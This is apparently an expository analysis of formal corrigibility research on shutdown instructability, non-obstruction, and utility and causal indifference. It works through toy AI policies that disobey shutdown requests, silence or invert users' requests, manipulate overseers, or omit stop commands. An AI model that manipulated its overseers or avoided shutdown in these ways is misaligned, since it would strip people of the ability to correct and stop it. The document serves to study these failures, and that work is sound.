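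The three conditions cover most of Soares and colleagues' informal account of corrigibility. On Carey and Everitt's reading, obedience covers assistance with shutdown. It also covers broken switches and subagents that keep running, since a shutdown request must result in shutdown and S=0 means that subagents have shut down too. Vigilance covers part of the ban on manipulation and deception, but still allows manipulation that doesn't prevent a needed shutdown request.

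Soares and colleagues wrote that a corrigible system must not *attempt* to manipulate its programmers. Formalising that requirement would take a formal account of intent, whereas shutdown instructability concerns only the AI's behaviour and its consequences. Carey and Everitt count this as an advantage, because one can test behaviour without access to an AI's internals and without assuming that it maximises a utility function.

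### Why shutdown instructability implies benefit

Any shutdown-instructable policy is beneficial, meaning E[U] ≥ 0 (Proposition 6). In outline, Carey and Everitt prove this by sorting the situations the human might face into two groups and showing that the AI does at least as well as shutdown in both.

1. Let A be the set of all observations pa^H that have positive probability and satisfy E[U | pa^H] < E[U_{S=0} | pa^H]. These are the situations in which a vigilant human has to ask for shutdown.
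2. Since the policy ensures vigilance, H=0 in every situation in A. An obedient AI shuts down when H is set to 0, and here H is already 0, so by consistency it shuts down. Hence P(S=0 | pa^H) = 1 throughout A.
3. Expected utility is an average over situations, E[U] = Σ P(pa^H) E[U | pa^H]. Outside A, each term E[U | pa^H] is at least E[U_{S=0} | pa^H], because otherwise the situation would be in A. Inside A the two are equal, because the AI has shut down.
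4. So E[U] is at least Σ P(pa^H) E[U_{S=0} | pa^H]. This sum equals E[U_{S=0}], because the human's observations come before the AI's second decision and forcing a shutdown afterwards doesn't change how likely they are.
5. By caution, E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Therefore E[U] ≥ 0.

For respect-obey, a user who wants the chatbot gets utility 1, compared with 0 under shutdown, and a user who doesn't want it gets 0 either way. So E[U] = 1/2 and E[U_{S=0}] = 0.

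The set A is always empty for a shutdown-instructable policy. By step 2, the AI certainly shuts down in any situation in A, so the human gets exactly the utility of shutdown, which contradicts the strict inequality in step 1. (Carey and Everitt use this fact in an appendix, though not here.) So in any situation that the human can distinguish, a shutdown-instructable AI never leaves its human worse off in expectation than shutdown would. This result is stronger than the proposition and doesn't depend on caution.

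Step 2 of the proof uses obedience only for requests that the actual human makes, so on-distribution obedience is enough. Weakly shutdown-instructable policies are therefore beneficial too, and Proposition 6 does not need the part of the definition that holds for every overseer. That part is meant to keep the human in control if their goals or behaviour change, which Carey and Everitt's theorem about non-obstruction makes precise.

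Vigilance, on the other hand, has to hold with probability 1, and few real overseers never have a lapse. The same argument gives a bound for those who do. Suppose that the AI is obedient, that C=1 with probability η, and that running is never worse than shutdown by more than Δ. Whenever H=0 the AI is off and loses nothing relative to shutdown. All the expected loss therefore comes from runs with C=1, so

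E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] − ηΔ.

Invert-obey meets this bound exactly, with η = 1/2, Δ = 1 and a score of −1/2. The bound is reassuring if mistakes do little harm. But if Δ is 10,000, an overseer who lapses once in a thousand runs is guaranteed only a score of at least −10.

### Nayebi's independence result

Nayebi uses two small examples in his off-switch game to prove that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent (Proposition 2). This may seem to contradict the above.

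In one example, the AI's action is worth −2 to the human in every state, and shutdown is worth −1. The AI waits for the human's answer, tells the truth and obeys, and it meets all of the Soares criteria that apply in a single round. But this human always answers ON, so the AI always takes the action, and the human's expected utility is −2.

In the other example, an action is worth some ε between 0 and 1, and shutdown is worth 0. The AI says nothing, disables the switch and acts. This violates the criteria in several ways, but the human still gets ε, which is positive.

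The corrigible AI is not a counterexample to Proposition 6 because two of the proposition's conditions fail. The overseer isn't vigilant, because it says ON, which gives the human −2, when OFF would give −1. Caution also fails, because shutdown is worth −1. Fixing only one of these is not enough. If the overseer becomes vigilant, the AI shuts down and the human gets −1. If shutdown is worth 0 but the overseer still always says ON, the human still gets −2. With both fixes, the human gets 0 and the AI is beneficial.

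The AI that disables its switch is compatible with Proposition 6 because shutdown instructability is a sufficient condition for a policy to be beneficial, not a necessary one. The human loses an option that they had no reason to use, because acting is better than shutdown in every state. Nayebi himself assumes vigilance and caution in addition to the properties of his own agent design, and cites Proposition 6 to conclude that the result is beneficial.

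### Shutdown alignment

Shutdown instructability has a practical drawback, which is that somebody has to watch the AI constantly. An AI could instead work out for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown aligned (Definition 7) if

E[U | pa^H] < E[U_{S=0} | pa^H] ⟹ P(S=0 | pa^H) = 1

for every pa^H with positive probability. The premise is the same as in the definition of vigilance, but the conclusion is now that the AI shuts down, and the request H has disappeared. As with vigilance, the AI may also shut down when there is no need. Carey and Everitt expect that a real system of this kind would infer what people want from earlier interactions or other data.

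An AI that is certain to shut down can't do worse than shutdown, so the premise and the conclusion can't both be true. A is empty for the same reason. The implication therefore holds only if its premise is false, so shutdown alignment is equivalent to requiring that E[U | pa^H] ≥ E[U_{S=0} | pa^H] in every situation that arises.

Two of Carey and Everitt's results follow directly. A policy that is cautious and shutdown aligned is beneficial (Proposition 8), because averaging over situations gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Every shutdown-instructable policy is shutdown aligned (Proposition 9), because A is empty for such a policy.

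Invert-disobey is a counterexample to the converse of Proposition 9. The table lists the verdicts for the six chatbot policies with the original user, plus silence-disobey, which silences its user and then does the opposite of the request. All seven policies are cautious.

| AI policy | Obedient | P(C=0) | Shutdown instructable | Shutdown aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| respect-obey | yes | 1 | yes | yes |
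| invert-obey | yes | 1/2 | no | no |
| invert-disobey | no | 1 | no | yes |
| silence-obey | yes | 1/2 | no | no |
| silence-ignore | no | 1/2 | no | no |
| silence-disobey | no | 1 | weakly | yes |
| always-off | yes | 1 | yes | yes |

Every shutdown-aligned policy in the table has P(C=0) = 1. This holds in general, because if the AI never does worse than shutdown, the human never needs to request shutdown. A policy is therefore weakly shutdown instructable exactly when it is shutdown aligned, cautious and obedient on distribution. Replacing on-distribution obedience with obedience gives full shutdown instructability.

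Invert-disobey therefore lacks only obedience to be shutdown instructable. The chatbot behaves well only if it has read its user correctly. With the immune user, whose requests it can't invert, disobeying means running when L=0 and stopping when L=1. Expected utility falls from 1/2 to −1/2, and the chatbot is no longer shutdown aligned.

Respect-obey can score −1/2 too, with the contrarian user. But that user could always get 0 by asking for shutdown every time, and a user who does this with invert-disobey finds that it never stops. (Someone who had worked out the trick could switch it off by begging it to continue.)

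### When alignment leads to obedience

Carey and Everitt argue that in some circumstances an AI can be shutdown aligned only by letting the human make an accurate request and then following it. Their Theorem 10 says that a shutdown-aligned policy is weakly shutdown instructable if it has four properties:

- no indiscriminate shutdown: P(S=0) ≠ 1, so the AI doesn't shut down every time;
- control over shutdown: P(D2=S) = 1, so what the AI chooses at D2 is what happens;
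- uncertainty: if the human is ever non-vigilant or ever asks for shutdown, then whatever the AI observes at D2, there is a positive probability that shutdown is better for the human;
- caution: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

Invert-disobey can defy its user without risk because it has no uncertainty about what the user wants. When it receives H=0, it can infer that L=1 and that it is welcome. An AI that could never be sure of this would take a risk each time it overrode a request.

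The proof is by contraposition. Suppose that the human is sometimes not vigilant, or that the AI sometimes defies a request. By the uncertainty condition, shutdown might then be better for the human whatever the AI observes. But the AI doesn't always shut down, so it keeps running after at least one observation. It therefore sometimes runs when shutdown would be better, so it isn't shutdown aligned.

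As stated, however, the theorem applies to very few cases. The proof uses only the fact that the human sometimes requests shutdown, which is enough to trigger the uncertainty condition. It never uses the assumption that the AI defies a request. So the same argument shows that a shutdown-aligned AI with these properties never receives a shutdown request, and is obedient on distribution only because it has no requests to disobey. Respect-obey, the obvious example of an aligned AI that follows accurate requests, doesn't satisfy the conditions. Its user sometimes asks for shutdown, but when the user says "continue", the chatbot can be certain that it is welcome.

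A narrower uncertainty condition is closer to what Carey and Everitt have in mind. It requires the chatbot to be unsure only after a shutdown request, so that whenever it receives H=0 there is some chance that L=0. Under this condition, a chatbot that kept running after such a request would sometimes run for a user who wanted it gone, so it would not be shutdown aligned. An aligned chatbot must therefore comply with every shutdown request it receives. Respect-obey meets this condition and invert-disobey doesn't.

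Even so, this argument yields only weak shutdown instructability. The chatbot complies because a request it has received might be right, which gives it no reason to comply with requests its user would never make.

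## Non-obstruction: varying the overseer's goals and policy together

When people change their minds, they may make requests they would never have made before. Carey and Everitt therefore test whether a human is in control by asking whether the AI would still obey if the human came to want something different. They take the idea from Alexander Turner, who proposed in 2020 that an AI should be non-obstructive. For a whole range of things people might want, switching on such an AI leaves them at least as able to get those things as they would have been without it. Turner suggested that non-obstruction is an underlying reason for wanting AI systems to be corrigible.

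His definition starts with a set Γ of goals, each of which assigns a payoff to every way things could turn out. A function called pol gives the human a policy for each goal, so pol(P) is what the human would do if they wanted P. The AI has a single policy, which stays fixed. Let V_P(on) be the expected payoff, by the standard of P, if the human switches the AI on and follows pol(P). Let V_P(off) be the expected payoff if the human follows pol(P) with the AI off. The AI is non-obstructive with respect to Γ if

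V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every goal P in Γ.

### Pancakes, donuts and dogs

Turner uses a small game to show when an AI with a fixed policy can only suit people with one kind of goal. The human first decides whether to switch on an AI. If it stays off, the human chooses between donuts and dogs. If it is on, the AI chooses between pancakes, donuts and dogs, and the game ends.

This AI will obstruct someone whatever it picks. Picking pancakes obstructs anyone who prefers donuts or dogs, picking donuts obstructs dog lovers, and picking dogs obstructs donut lovers. Once the AI is on, the outcome is the same whatever the human wants, so the mutual information between goal and outcome is zero.

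Suppose the AI has one more move in the game: it can make pancakes available and let the human choose between all three options. The table gives the payoffs for three people who each care about only one outcome, worth 1 to them.

| | Wants dogs | Wants donuts | Wants pancakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI off | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AI picks pancakes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AI picks donuts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AI picks dogs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
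| AI lets the human choose | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last row is at least as good as the first in every column. The AI's policy is still fixed, and the AI doesn't need to know what the human wants. The outcome varies with the goal because the human's policy changes with the goal.

Applying the definition requires some common sense. Switching on any AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever switches one on, so Γ should leave out goals like that. The comparison should cover a reasonable period, such as a year, and allow for tiny losses. The definition concerns what actually happens, not what the AI is trying to do, so a well-meaning AI counts as obstructive if switching it on sets off a nuclear bomb through a freak chain of events.

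An AI can also be non-obstructive without being correctable, or the reverse. An AI that hides, pays people back for the energy it uses and ignores every instruction does not harm most human goals, although nobody can correct it. Another AI might accept every correction but act so fast that it does damage before anyone can correct it.

### Replacing goals and policies in pairs

Carey and Everitt adapt this idea to their model of the shutdown problem. They represent a change of mind by replacing the function that determines the human's utility with g^U and the overseer policy with g^H. For example, a user who comes to like a chatbot has a new g^U, and also a new g^H if they stop asking it to shut down.

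An AI policy weakly outperforms shutdown (Definition 11) if

E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}],

where U_{S=0} is again the human's utility under a forced shutdown. The policy is non-obstructive with respect to a list of pairs (Definition 12) if it weakly outperforms shutdown after each pair of replacements.

The sign has to be ≥, as it is in Carey's thesis, because a strict inequality would make the theorem below false. Under that theorem, every policy that is obedient and ensures vigilance is non-obstructive. The always-off chatbot meets both conditions, but it gives its user exactly what shutdown gives, so it would fail a strict inequality.

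Turner's function pol assigns each goal one policy, presumably a fairly sensible one. Pairing any utility function with any overseer policy is less restrictive. The same goal can appear with several policies, and the overseer's goals can change while their policy stays the same.

The two definitions also use different baselines. Turner compares switching the AI on with leaving it off. Carey and Everitt's baseline, E[U_{S=0}], is what the human gets if the AI shuts down after it has already made its first decision, D1. In the earlier example, an AI makes a firm's accounts unreadable, and the firm loses 3 while the AI runs but would lose 10 if the AI were stopped. If the firm would have lost nothing by never switching the AI on, Turner's comparison is −3 against 0, and the AI is obstructive. Carey and Everitt's comparison is −3 against −10, and the AI passes. They acknowledge that their version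 lets an AI avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, which is why their theorem does not use caution.

### Changes of mind that preserve vigilance

An AI that takes orders cannot protect a human who starts giving the wrong ones, so Carey and Everitt limit the pairs they consider. A pair preserves vigilance under an AI policy (Definition 13) if the human remains vigilant after the replacement in every run of the model where they were vigilant before it. In symbols, C(ε) = 0 implies C_{g^H,g^U}(ε) = 0, where ε is the random noise that fixes a run and C = 0 means the human is vigilant.

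With respect-obey, the original user is always vigilant, so a pair preserves vigilance only if the new user is always vigilant too. Shutdown is worth 0 in every row of the table below.

| New utility | New request | Preserves vigilance? | E[U] under respect-obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| S(2L − 1), as before | L, as before | yes | 1/2 |
| S(1 − 2L), tastes reversed | 1 − L | yes | 1/2 |
| −S, never wants the chatbot | 0 | yes | 0 |
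| −S, never wants the chatbot | L, as before | no | −1/2 |
| S(2L − 1), as before | 1 − L | no | −1/2 |

In the fourth row, the user no longer likes the chatbot but still asks for it out of habit. The last row shows the contrarian user. Respect-obey does worse than shutdown with both users, so if every pair of goal and policy counted, even respect-obey would be obstructive.

Only vigilance needs this restriction, since obedience already carries over to every overseer whose policy the AI can't observe.

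### Why obedience and vigilance are enough

According to Theorem 14, an AI policy is non-obstructive for every vigilance-preserving pair of overseer goals and policy if and only if it satisfies two clauses of shutdown instructability, obedience and ensured vigilance.

To prove the first half, suppose a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance. For any vigilance-preserving pair, the new human is vigilant with probability 1 because the old one was.

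The AI is also still obedient. The new utility function can't affect whether the AI shuts down, since U lies downstream of S. The new overseer policy makes no difference either, since do(H=0) overrides whatever request the policy would have produced.

So both clauses still hold after the replacement. The proof that shutdown-instructable policies are beneficial uses only these two clauses to show that E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}], and uses caution only to show that E[U_{S=0}] isn't negative. The proof of the inequality also works for the new human, so the AI weakly outperforms shutdown.

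### A penalty where the AI fails

The other half is more surprising, because it means that for any failure of obedience or vigilance, however rare, there is a possible human who would be better off with the AI shut down. Carey and Everitt prove this by constructing a human who cares very much about avoiding that particular failure.

Suppose first that the policy doesn't ensure vigilance. Let A again be the set of situations in which a vigilant human has to ask for shutdown. We keep the overseer policy fixed and change the utility function so that the human gets −α whenever the AI keeps running in a situation in A, where α is large enough that −α is worse than any value of the original utility function.

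This change preserves vigilance. For situations in A, shutdown was already better, and the penalty only makes running worse. Outside A, nothing has changed. So the human should ask for shutdown in exactly the same situations as before, and since the requests are also the same, the human is vigilant in the same runs.

The human sometimes lapses, so with positive probability a situation in A arises in which they fail to ask for shutdown. By the definition of A, the AI might not shut down in that situation, so the penalty applies with positive probability. Increasing α lowers E[U] without limit but doesn't change E[U_{S=0}], because the penalty never applies when the AI has shut down. For a large enough α, the AI does worse than shutdown.

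Silence-obey shows why the penalty is necessary. With the original user, its expected utility is 0, the same as shutdown, so the user's silence seems harmless. But if an unwanted conversation is worth −10 to the user instead of −1, expected utility drops to ½(1) + ½(−10) = −4.5, while shutdown is still worth 0.

Suppose the human is always vigilant but the AI is disobedient. Then, in some situation, the AI might keep running if the request were set to shutdown. Carey and Everitt change the overseer policy so that the human requests shutdown in that situation, and change the utility function so that the human gets −α whenever the AI ignores a shutdown request. The human is still vigilant because they now request shutdown in the chosen situation and behave as before elsewhere. The AI ignores the new request with positive probability, so a large α again makes the expected outcome worse for the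 human than shutdown.

(There is a small gap in this step if the overseer's requests are partly random. In some other situation the human might sometimes ask for shutdown and sometimes not, and the AI might ignore the requests. The penalty would then make running worse than shutdown there, and the human would lapse whenever they didn't ask. Applying the penalty only in the chosen situation closes the gap.)

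Silence-disobey is a good test of this second construction. The chatbot is always off with its actual user, so changing the utility function alone could not make it worse than shutdown. The user's request has to change too. Suppose a user who wants the chatbot now asks for shutdown when it tries to silence them. The chatbot disobeys and runs, which is worth +1 under the old utility function. If being ignored is instead worth −10 to this user, expected utility becomes ½(−10) + ½(0) = −5.

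Silence-disobey is only weakly shutdown instructable, which was enough to make a policy beneficial but is not enough for non-obstruction. Non-obstruction also depends on how the policy responds to requests that the actual overseer never makes, because a person with other goals might make them.

### Which goals the theorem needs

The same reasoning separates obedience from shutdown alignment. Invert-disobey is shutdown aligned with its original user. Carey and Everitt change the user's utility so that the user only wants the chatbot to obey, without changing the user's requests. Invert-disobey then has an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutdown.

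These numbers fit a user who gets +1 when the chatbot does as they ask and −1 when it doesn't. Invert-disobey never does as they ask. A forced shutdown matches the request half the time, so the user averages 0. The change also preserves vigilance, because when L=1 the user asks for shutdown, and when L=0 the chatbot is going to shut down anyway. So shutdown alignment doesn't imply non-obstruction for vigilance-preserving pairs (Proposition 15).

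Carey and Everitt add that a different restriction on the pairs might suit shutdown-aligned policies better. But shutdown-instructable policies would also be non-obstructive under that restriction, because they are all shutdown aligned.

How much this matters depends on which goals one considers. In a comment on Turner's proposal, Michael Dennis conjectured that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt say that Theorem 14 partly confirms this, which is true for the set of all vigilance-preserving pairs. That set includes pairs in which the overseer would suffer enormously if one particular request were ignored, whatever the practical consequences.

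If someone who minds being disobeyed asks the AI that hides and bothers no one to shut down, and it doesn't, it obstructs them. It wouldn't obstruct people with ordinary goals, since they would lose nothing they cared about. Theorem 14 therefore shows that obedience is necessary if one can't say in advance which acts of disobedience people might come to object to. It doesn't show that an AI must be obedient to avoid obstructing the goals people are likely to have.

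### Misjudging the overseer

An AI can also fail when the human's goals stay the same and only the overseer policy differs. Carey and Everitt give an example from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an AI tries to maximise the human's utility and learns what the human wants from their behaviour.

A person wants one of three things, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with equal probability. The AI can do any of them, and 0 means shutting down. Left alone, the person asks for what they want. If the AI manipulates them, the request comes out shifted. With one overseer it moves up by one, so 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2, and 2 becomes 0. With another it moves up by two. (The text of the example describes the second overseer as always honest, but the formula in the figure has the shift of two.)

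An AI that is confident it faces the first overseer can manipulate them, then subtract one from their request to find out what they want. With the second overseer, the same rule always gives the wrong answer. Carey and Everitt report that the CIRL agent gets more than 2/3 if it has guessed the overseer correctly and −2/3 if it hasn't. An agent that obeys without manipulating the overseer gets 2/3 with either one.

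The figure for the obedient agent is correct. If nobody has manipulated the person, the right action is worth +1, the wrong one −1 and shutdown 0, so obedience earns (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3. But the printed utility formula also adds a point whenever the AI has manipulated the person and keeps running. The formula is U = S(2[D2=L] + D1 − 1), where the square bracket is 1 if the AI does what the person wants and 0 otherwise. After manipulation, the right action is therefore worth +2 and the wrong one 0. The manipulating policy earns 4/3 with the overseer it expects and 0 with the other, so it never does worse than shutdown.

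A smaller bonus for manipulation gives results close to the reported ones. With no bonus, the AI would have no reason to manipulate anyone, because it already learns everything from honest requests. The table compares the two agents with a bonus of 0.1, which makes the right action worth 1.1 and the wrong one −0.9.

| | Requests shift by one | Requests shift by two |
|---|---|---|
| CIRL agent expecting a shift of one | (0 + 1.1 + 1.1)/3 ≈ 0.73 | (−0.9 − 0.9 + 0)/3 = −0.6 |
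| Obedient agent | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Manipulation is worth the risk only if the CIRL agent is more than 95% sure that it faces the first overseer. So the example involves an AI that is confident and wrong, and doesn't show that CIRL agents generally behave this way.

Carey and Everitt also say that exchanging one overseer for the other preserves vigilance, but with the smaller bonus it doesn't. When the second person wants the AI off, manipulation turns their request into a 2, and the AI subtracts one and carries out action 1. Vigilance fails because the person needed a shutdown and didn't ask for it.

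An overseer who responds to manipulation by always asking for shutdown is vigilant, since they ask whenever they need to. The CIRL agent interprets each request of 0 as a garbled 2 and does 2, which earns (−0.9 − 0.9 + 1.1)/3 ≈ −0.23. It is therefore obstructive even for a vigilance-preserving pair. The obedient agent still gets 2/3, because it doesn't manipulate anyone and so never triggers this overseer's response.

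### What the comparison leaves out

Non-obstruction compares each goal with its own baseline, which rules out some changes that most people would welcome. Suppose people haven't yet worked out whether they want P or Q, and follow the same plan in either case. The plan achieves 100% of what is possible for Q but only 40% for P. An AI knows another plan that would achieve 99% for Q and 95% for P.

If the AI tells people about the second plan and they adopt it, those who turn out to want Q end up 1% worse off than they would have been without the AI. By Turner's inequality, the AI has obstructed them. An AI designed to satisfy the inequality would therefore have a reason not to mention the plan, although almost anyone who was unsure between P and Q would want to know about it.

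Allowing a margin helps in this case. The definition could require only that, for each goal, people achieve 98% of what they would have achieved without the AI. But nobody seems to have a rule for how large the margin should be. It would depend on how well people would do without the AI, which might vary greatly between goals. For example, without the AI, people might hurriedly rebuild the world to suit lovers of 1980s hairstyles and later regret it. Anyone who really had that goal would do extremely well, and a non-obstructive AI would have to protect their success at everyone else's expense.

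Another possible repair is to change the baseline to a world where the AI is off but people know everything it knows. The AI could then no longer justify its silence by pointing to how people would have done without its knowledge. But real people could never have reached this standard on their own, and it is unclear whether any AI could meet it for a broad set of goals.

The ordinary baseline has problems too. If some other AI would destroy the world anyway, an AI that destroys it first does not count as obstructing anyone. And if people would react to a failed start by switching on a near-identical system, "off" is hardly different from "on". Another possible baseline is what people could achieve by their own efforts over a month or so, which is probably what most readers already imagine. That is good enough for thinking about why an AI might be dangerous, though it is hard to say exactly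 which technologies count as part of people's own efforts. Carey and Everitt's baseline is exact, at least within the model, but it includes the effects of whatever the AI has already done by the time it shuts down.

The result also depends on how competent pol assumes people to be. If pol overstates their competence, an AI could pass the test by leaving them in a situation that only a flawless planner could survive. If pol describes them accurately, the test can give odd results. Suppose an AI gives people money and switches itself off, and one of them uses software with a bug that makes it maximise what they want to minimise. The money leaves this person worse off, so under the test the AI has obstructed them.

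A perfectly corrigible AI can't save hopeless overseers either. Non-obstruction can explain why corrigibility is worth having as long as people are reasonably good at pursuing their goals. It would need much more to be a guarantee for every possible overseer, and Carey and Everitt get their theorem by excluding the pairs in which the human stops being vigilant.

Which pairs they leave out depends partly on the AI. Consider the earlier plan, which is worth +1 nine times out of ten and −5 otherwise. The AI is obedient, and the human asks for shutdown whenever they see that a case is bad. Suppose the human's goals change so that a bad case is worth −20 to them instead of −5. If the AI lets them see which cases are bad, they still ask for shutdown in those cases and still get 0.9 on average. This change preserves vigilance, and Theorem 14 covers it.

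If the AI hides the bad cases, the human never asks for shutdown. That was acceptable when the plan was worth 0.4 on average, but the plan is now worth 0.9(1) + 0.1(−20) = −1.1. The same change in goals makes the human non-vigilant, so the theorem no longer covers this case. Both AIs are non-obstructive for all vigilance-preserving pairs, but fewer pairs preserve vigilance when the AI hides information.

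## Objectives that condition or intervene on the shutdown request

The definitions so far are tests that an AI policy either passes or fails. Developers choose a policy only indirectly, by choosing the objective the AI optimises, and an AI with almost any objective has a reason to keep running. Indifference methods change the objective to remove this reason. Whether the resulting AI is obedient, or leaves its overseer vigilant, depends on which policies score best under the new objective.

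All these methods have the AI rate its plans as though the shutdown request were no obstacle. Utility indifference conditions on the absence of a shutdown request, causal indifference sets the request by intervention, and a newer method by Rubi Hudson evaluates plans as if the AI could refuse the request without penalty.

### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010, and Soares and colleagues developed it. In Carey and Everitt's version, the agent has two reward functions. R^N rewards its normal task. R^S = −k[S≠0] applies after a shutdown request, and gives a reward of −k if the agent is still running and 0 if it isn't.

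With only these two rewards, the agent would care which request it received and would try to influence it. Utility indifference prevents this by paying compensation after a shutdown request:

f(π₁) = E[R^N | H=1] − E[R^S | H=0].

Here π₁ is the agent's rule for its first decision, and both expectations assume the agent makes its second decision as well as it can. Once π₁ is fixed, f is a constant, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice at D2. An agent that has received H=0 still does best by shutting down, if it can.

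At D1 the compensation changes everything. Let p be the probability of a shutdown request. The agent's expected total is

(1−p)E[R^N | H=1] + p(E[R^S | H=0] + f(π₁)) = E[R^N | H=1].

(The last line of the printed algorithm has R^N where R^S belongs. With R^N, the terms don't cancel.)

Since p has dropped out, the agent gains nothing merely by making a request more or less likely. But R^S has dropped out too, so at D1 the agent plans as if nobody will ask it to shut down, and treats any effort to prepare for a request as wasted.

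Suppose an AI runs a building site and writes the software for the machinery. The finished job is worth 10, adding a stop command subtracts 1, and k is 100.

| Software | R^N after H=1 | R^S after H=0 | Compensation f | Score, utility indifference | Score, causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stop command | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 | −90 |
| Stop command | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The utility-indifferent AI leaves out the stop command. Increasing k doesn't help, because the compensation grows by the same amount. This is the known weakness of utility indifference with subagents, and the same problem affects any equipment that matters only during a shutdown.

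Conditioning can also have the side effect of giving the AI a strong incentive to influence when the overseer asks for shutdown, though still none to influence how often. Suppose a business year is good or bad with equal probability, and the AI's work is worth 10 in a good year and 2 in a bad one. If the overseer's requests are independent of the year, E[R^N | H=1] is 6. If the AI can arrange for the overseer to ask for shutdown in exactly the bad years, E[R^N | H=1] rises to 10. Carey and Everitt describe utility-indifferent agents as having no incentive to influence the request, and they draw the method as though it fixed H at 1 from outside. That description is right for an intervention, but not in general for the conditional expectation in their algorithm.

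Carey and Everitt's Proposition 16 lists what would have to be true for utility indifference to work:

- every policy whose first decision maximises E[R^N | H=1] ensures vigilance;
- after any such first decision, there is some rule for D2 that makes the AI obedient on distribution;
- under every AI policy, both requests have positive probability;
- under every AI policy, E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, so caution comes for free.

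If all four hold, then for some k the method returns a weakly shutdown instructable policy. Such a policy is beneficial, but it may ignore requests that the actual overseer never makes.

The assumptions already contain most of the result. The first assumes vigilance, the last assumes caution, and the second excludes the building site, where no rule for D2 can stop machines that have no stop command. The proof only has to show that an AI that can obey will obey, which a large enough penalty ensures. If ζ is the largest absolute value the expected normal reward can take, the proof chooses k greater than 2ζ/P(S≠0, H=0) for every policy that sometimes defies a request. For example, if ζ is 10 and a policy defies a request in one of every thousand runs, k must exceed 20,000.

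The third assumption ensures that f is defined, since f contains an expectation conditional on H=0. If the chatbot silences its user, no shutdown request ever arrives and f is undefined. Even with this assumption, the result is still weak, because a request can have positive probability overall and still never occur in some situation. The objective doesn't constrain what the AI would do in that situation.

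### Causal indifference

Causal indifference replaces the conditions with interventions. The agent maximises

E[R^N | do(H=1)] + E[R^S | do(H=0)].

It prepares for both requests but ignores its own influence on which of them it will get.

In the building site example, the second term is the result of setting the request to shutdown after the AI has written its software. If the software has no stop command, the machines keep going and the AI loses 100 without compensation, so it accepts a loss of 1 to make them stoppable. The calculation includes both requests even if the overseer would never ask for shutdown, and the method doesn't need full support, because an intervention can set a request that has zero probability.

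Proposition 17 accordingly needs only two assumptions:

- for every k above some threshold, the policies that are optimal under the objective ensure vigilance and are cautious;
- at least one obedient policy exists.

For some k, causal indifference then returns a policy that is shutdown instructable in the full sense. It needs only one obedient policy to exist, because the penalty gives the AI a reason to find it, whereas utility indifference needed obedience to remain possible after *every* first decision it might favour. The proof is much the same, except that k must be large compared with 1/P(S≠0 | do(H=0)).

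The obedience is the strong kind, so it holds for every overseer whose policy the AI can't observe. This also follows from the objective, because both interventions overwrite the function that produces H, so the overseer policy doesn't appear in the score. The same chatbot policies therefore score highest with any of the other 63 users.

But vigilance depends on the overseer policy, so an objective that omits that policy can't score an AI policy higher for keeping the overseer vigilant. In the chatbot example, suppose the normal reward is 1 for running and 0 for being off, and k is 10.

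| AI policy | S under do(H=1) | S under do(H=0) | Causal-indifference score | User's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| respect-obey | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| invert-obey | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1/2 |
| silence-obey | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| always-off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| silence-ignore | 1 | 1 | −9 | 0 |
| invert-disobey | 0 | 1 | −10 | 1/2 |

The score sharply separates obedient policies from disobedient ones and discourages the chatbot from switching itself off for no reason. But respect-obey, invert-obey and silence-obey tie for first place. The score removes the chatbot's incentive to invert or silence its user's request but does not discourage it from doing either. The first assumption of Proposition 17 fails because two of the three best policies leave the user non-vigilant.

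### A small reward for manipulation

A small change can break such a tie in favor of the wrong action. In Carey and Everitt's Example 25, an AI can manipulate its overseer (D1=1) or leave them alone (D1=0). The overseer is equally likely to want the AI to run (L=1) or to want it off (L=0). An overseer who is left alone asks for what they want, but a manipulated overseer who wants the AI off fails to request shutdown half the time.

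The paper leaves the reward formulas to a figure, which Carey's thesis reproduces. After H=1, the AI's reward is

R₁ = γD1 + S, with γ > 0.

After H=0, the AI gets the highest reward by shutting down. It obeys under both methods, so only its choice at D1 remains to be determined.

- Under utility indifference, it maximises E[R₁ | H=1]. This is γ + 1 if it manipulates and 1 if it doesn't.
- Under causal indifference, it compares E[R₁ | do(H=1)], which is again γ + 1 or 1. The term for do(H=0) is the same either way, because the AI shuts down when asked.

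Both methods therefore manipulate, and Carey and Everitt give the human's expected utility as −1/4, which is worse than shutdown. (The printed formulas for H and U don't produce this figure, and the one for H doesn't fit the description either. Two small repairs do: set H = 1 whenever L = 1 or the manipulation succeeds, and let running be worth +1 to a human who wants it and −3 to one who doesn't. The human then gets +1 half the time, −3 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, or ½ − ¾ = −¼. Without manipulation they would get ½.)

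The term γD1 causes the problem because it rewards the AI for manipulation regardless of the shutdown request. Similarly, a chatbot might flatter its users because they then rate it more highly. If the flattery also makes it harder for them to leave, some may stay too long, but this is a side effect that neither objective counts for or against the plan.

The AI manipulates the overseer even if γ is only a millionth, but both methods would leave the overseer alone if γ were minus a millionth because manipulation took a little effort. The example violates only the assumption about vigilance. Shutdown always gives the human 0, both requests can occur, and the AI can always obey, as the two propositions require. Whether the vigilance assumption holds depends on the sign of γ, which a designer may never have thought of as relevant to shutdown.

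### Planning for a button that fails

Causal indifference has its own problems, which come from the intervention. Carey and Everitt credit the method to Jessica Taylor, who defined the objective in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016) mainly to show what goes wrong with it.

An intervention is a mathematical operation, so Taylor imagines a physical event to stand in for it. Somebody rolls a three-sided die. One outcome, with a tiny probability ε, triggers a hidden mechanism that stops the shutdown button from going down. Another, also with probability ε, triggers a mechanism that presses the button. On the third outcome, the button works normally. The AI sees whether the button goes down but doesn't see the die. Its utility function counts only the two rare cases, rewarding it for doing its normal task if the mechanism blocked the button and for shutting down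 if the mechanism pressed it.

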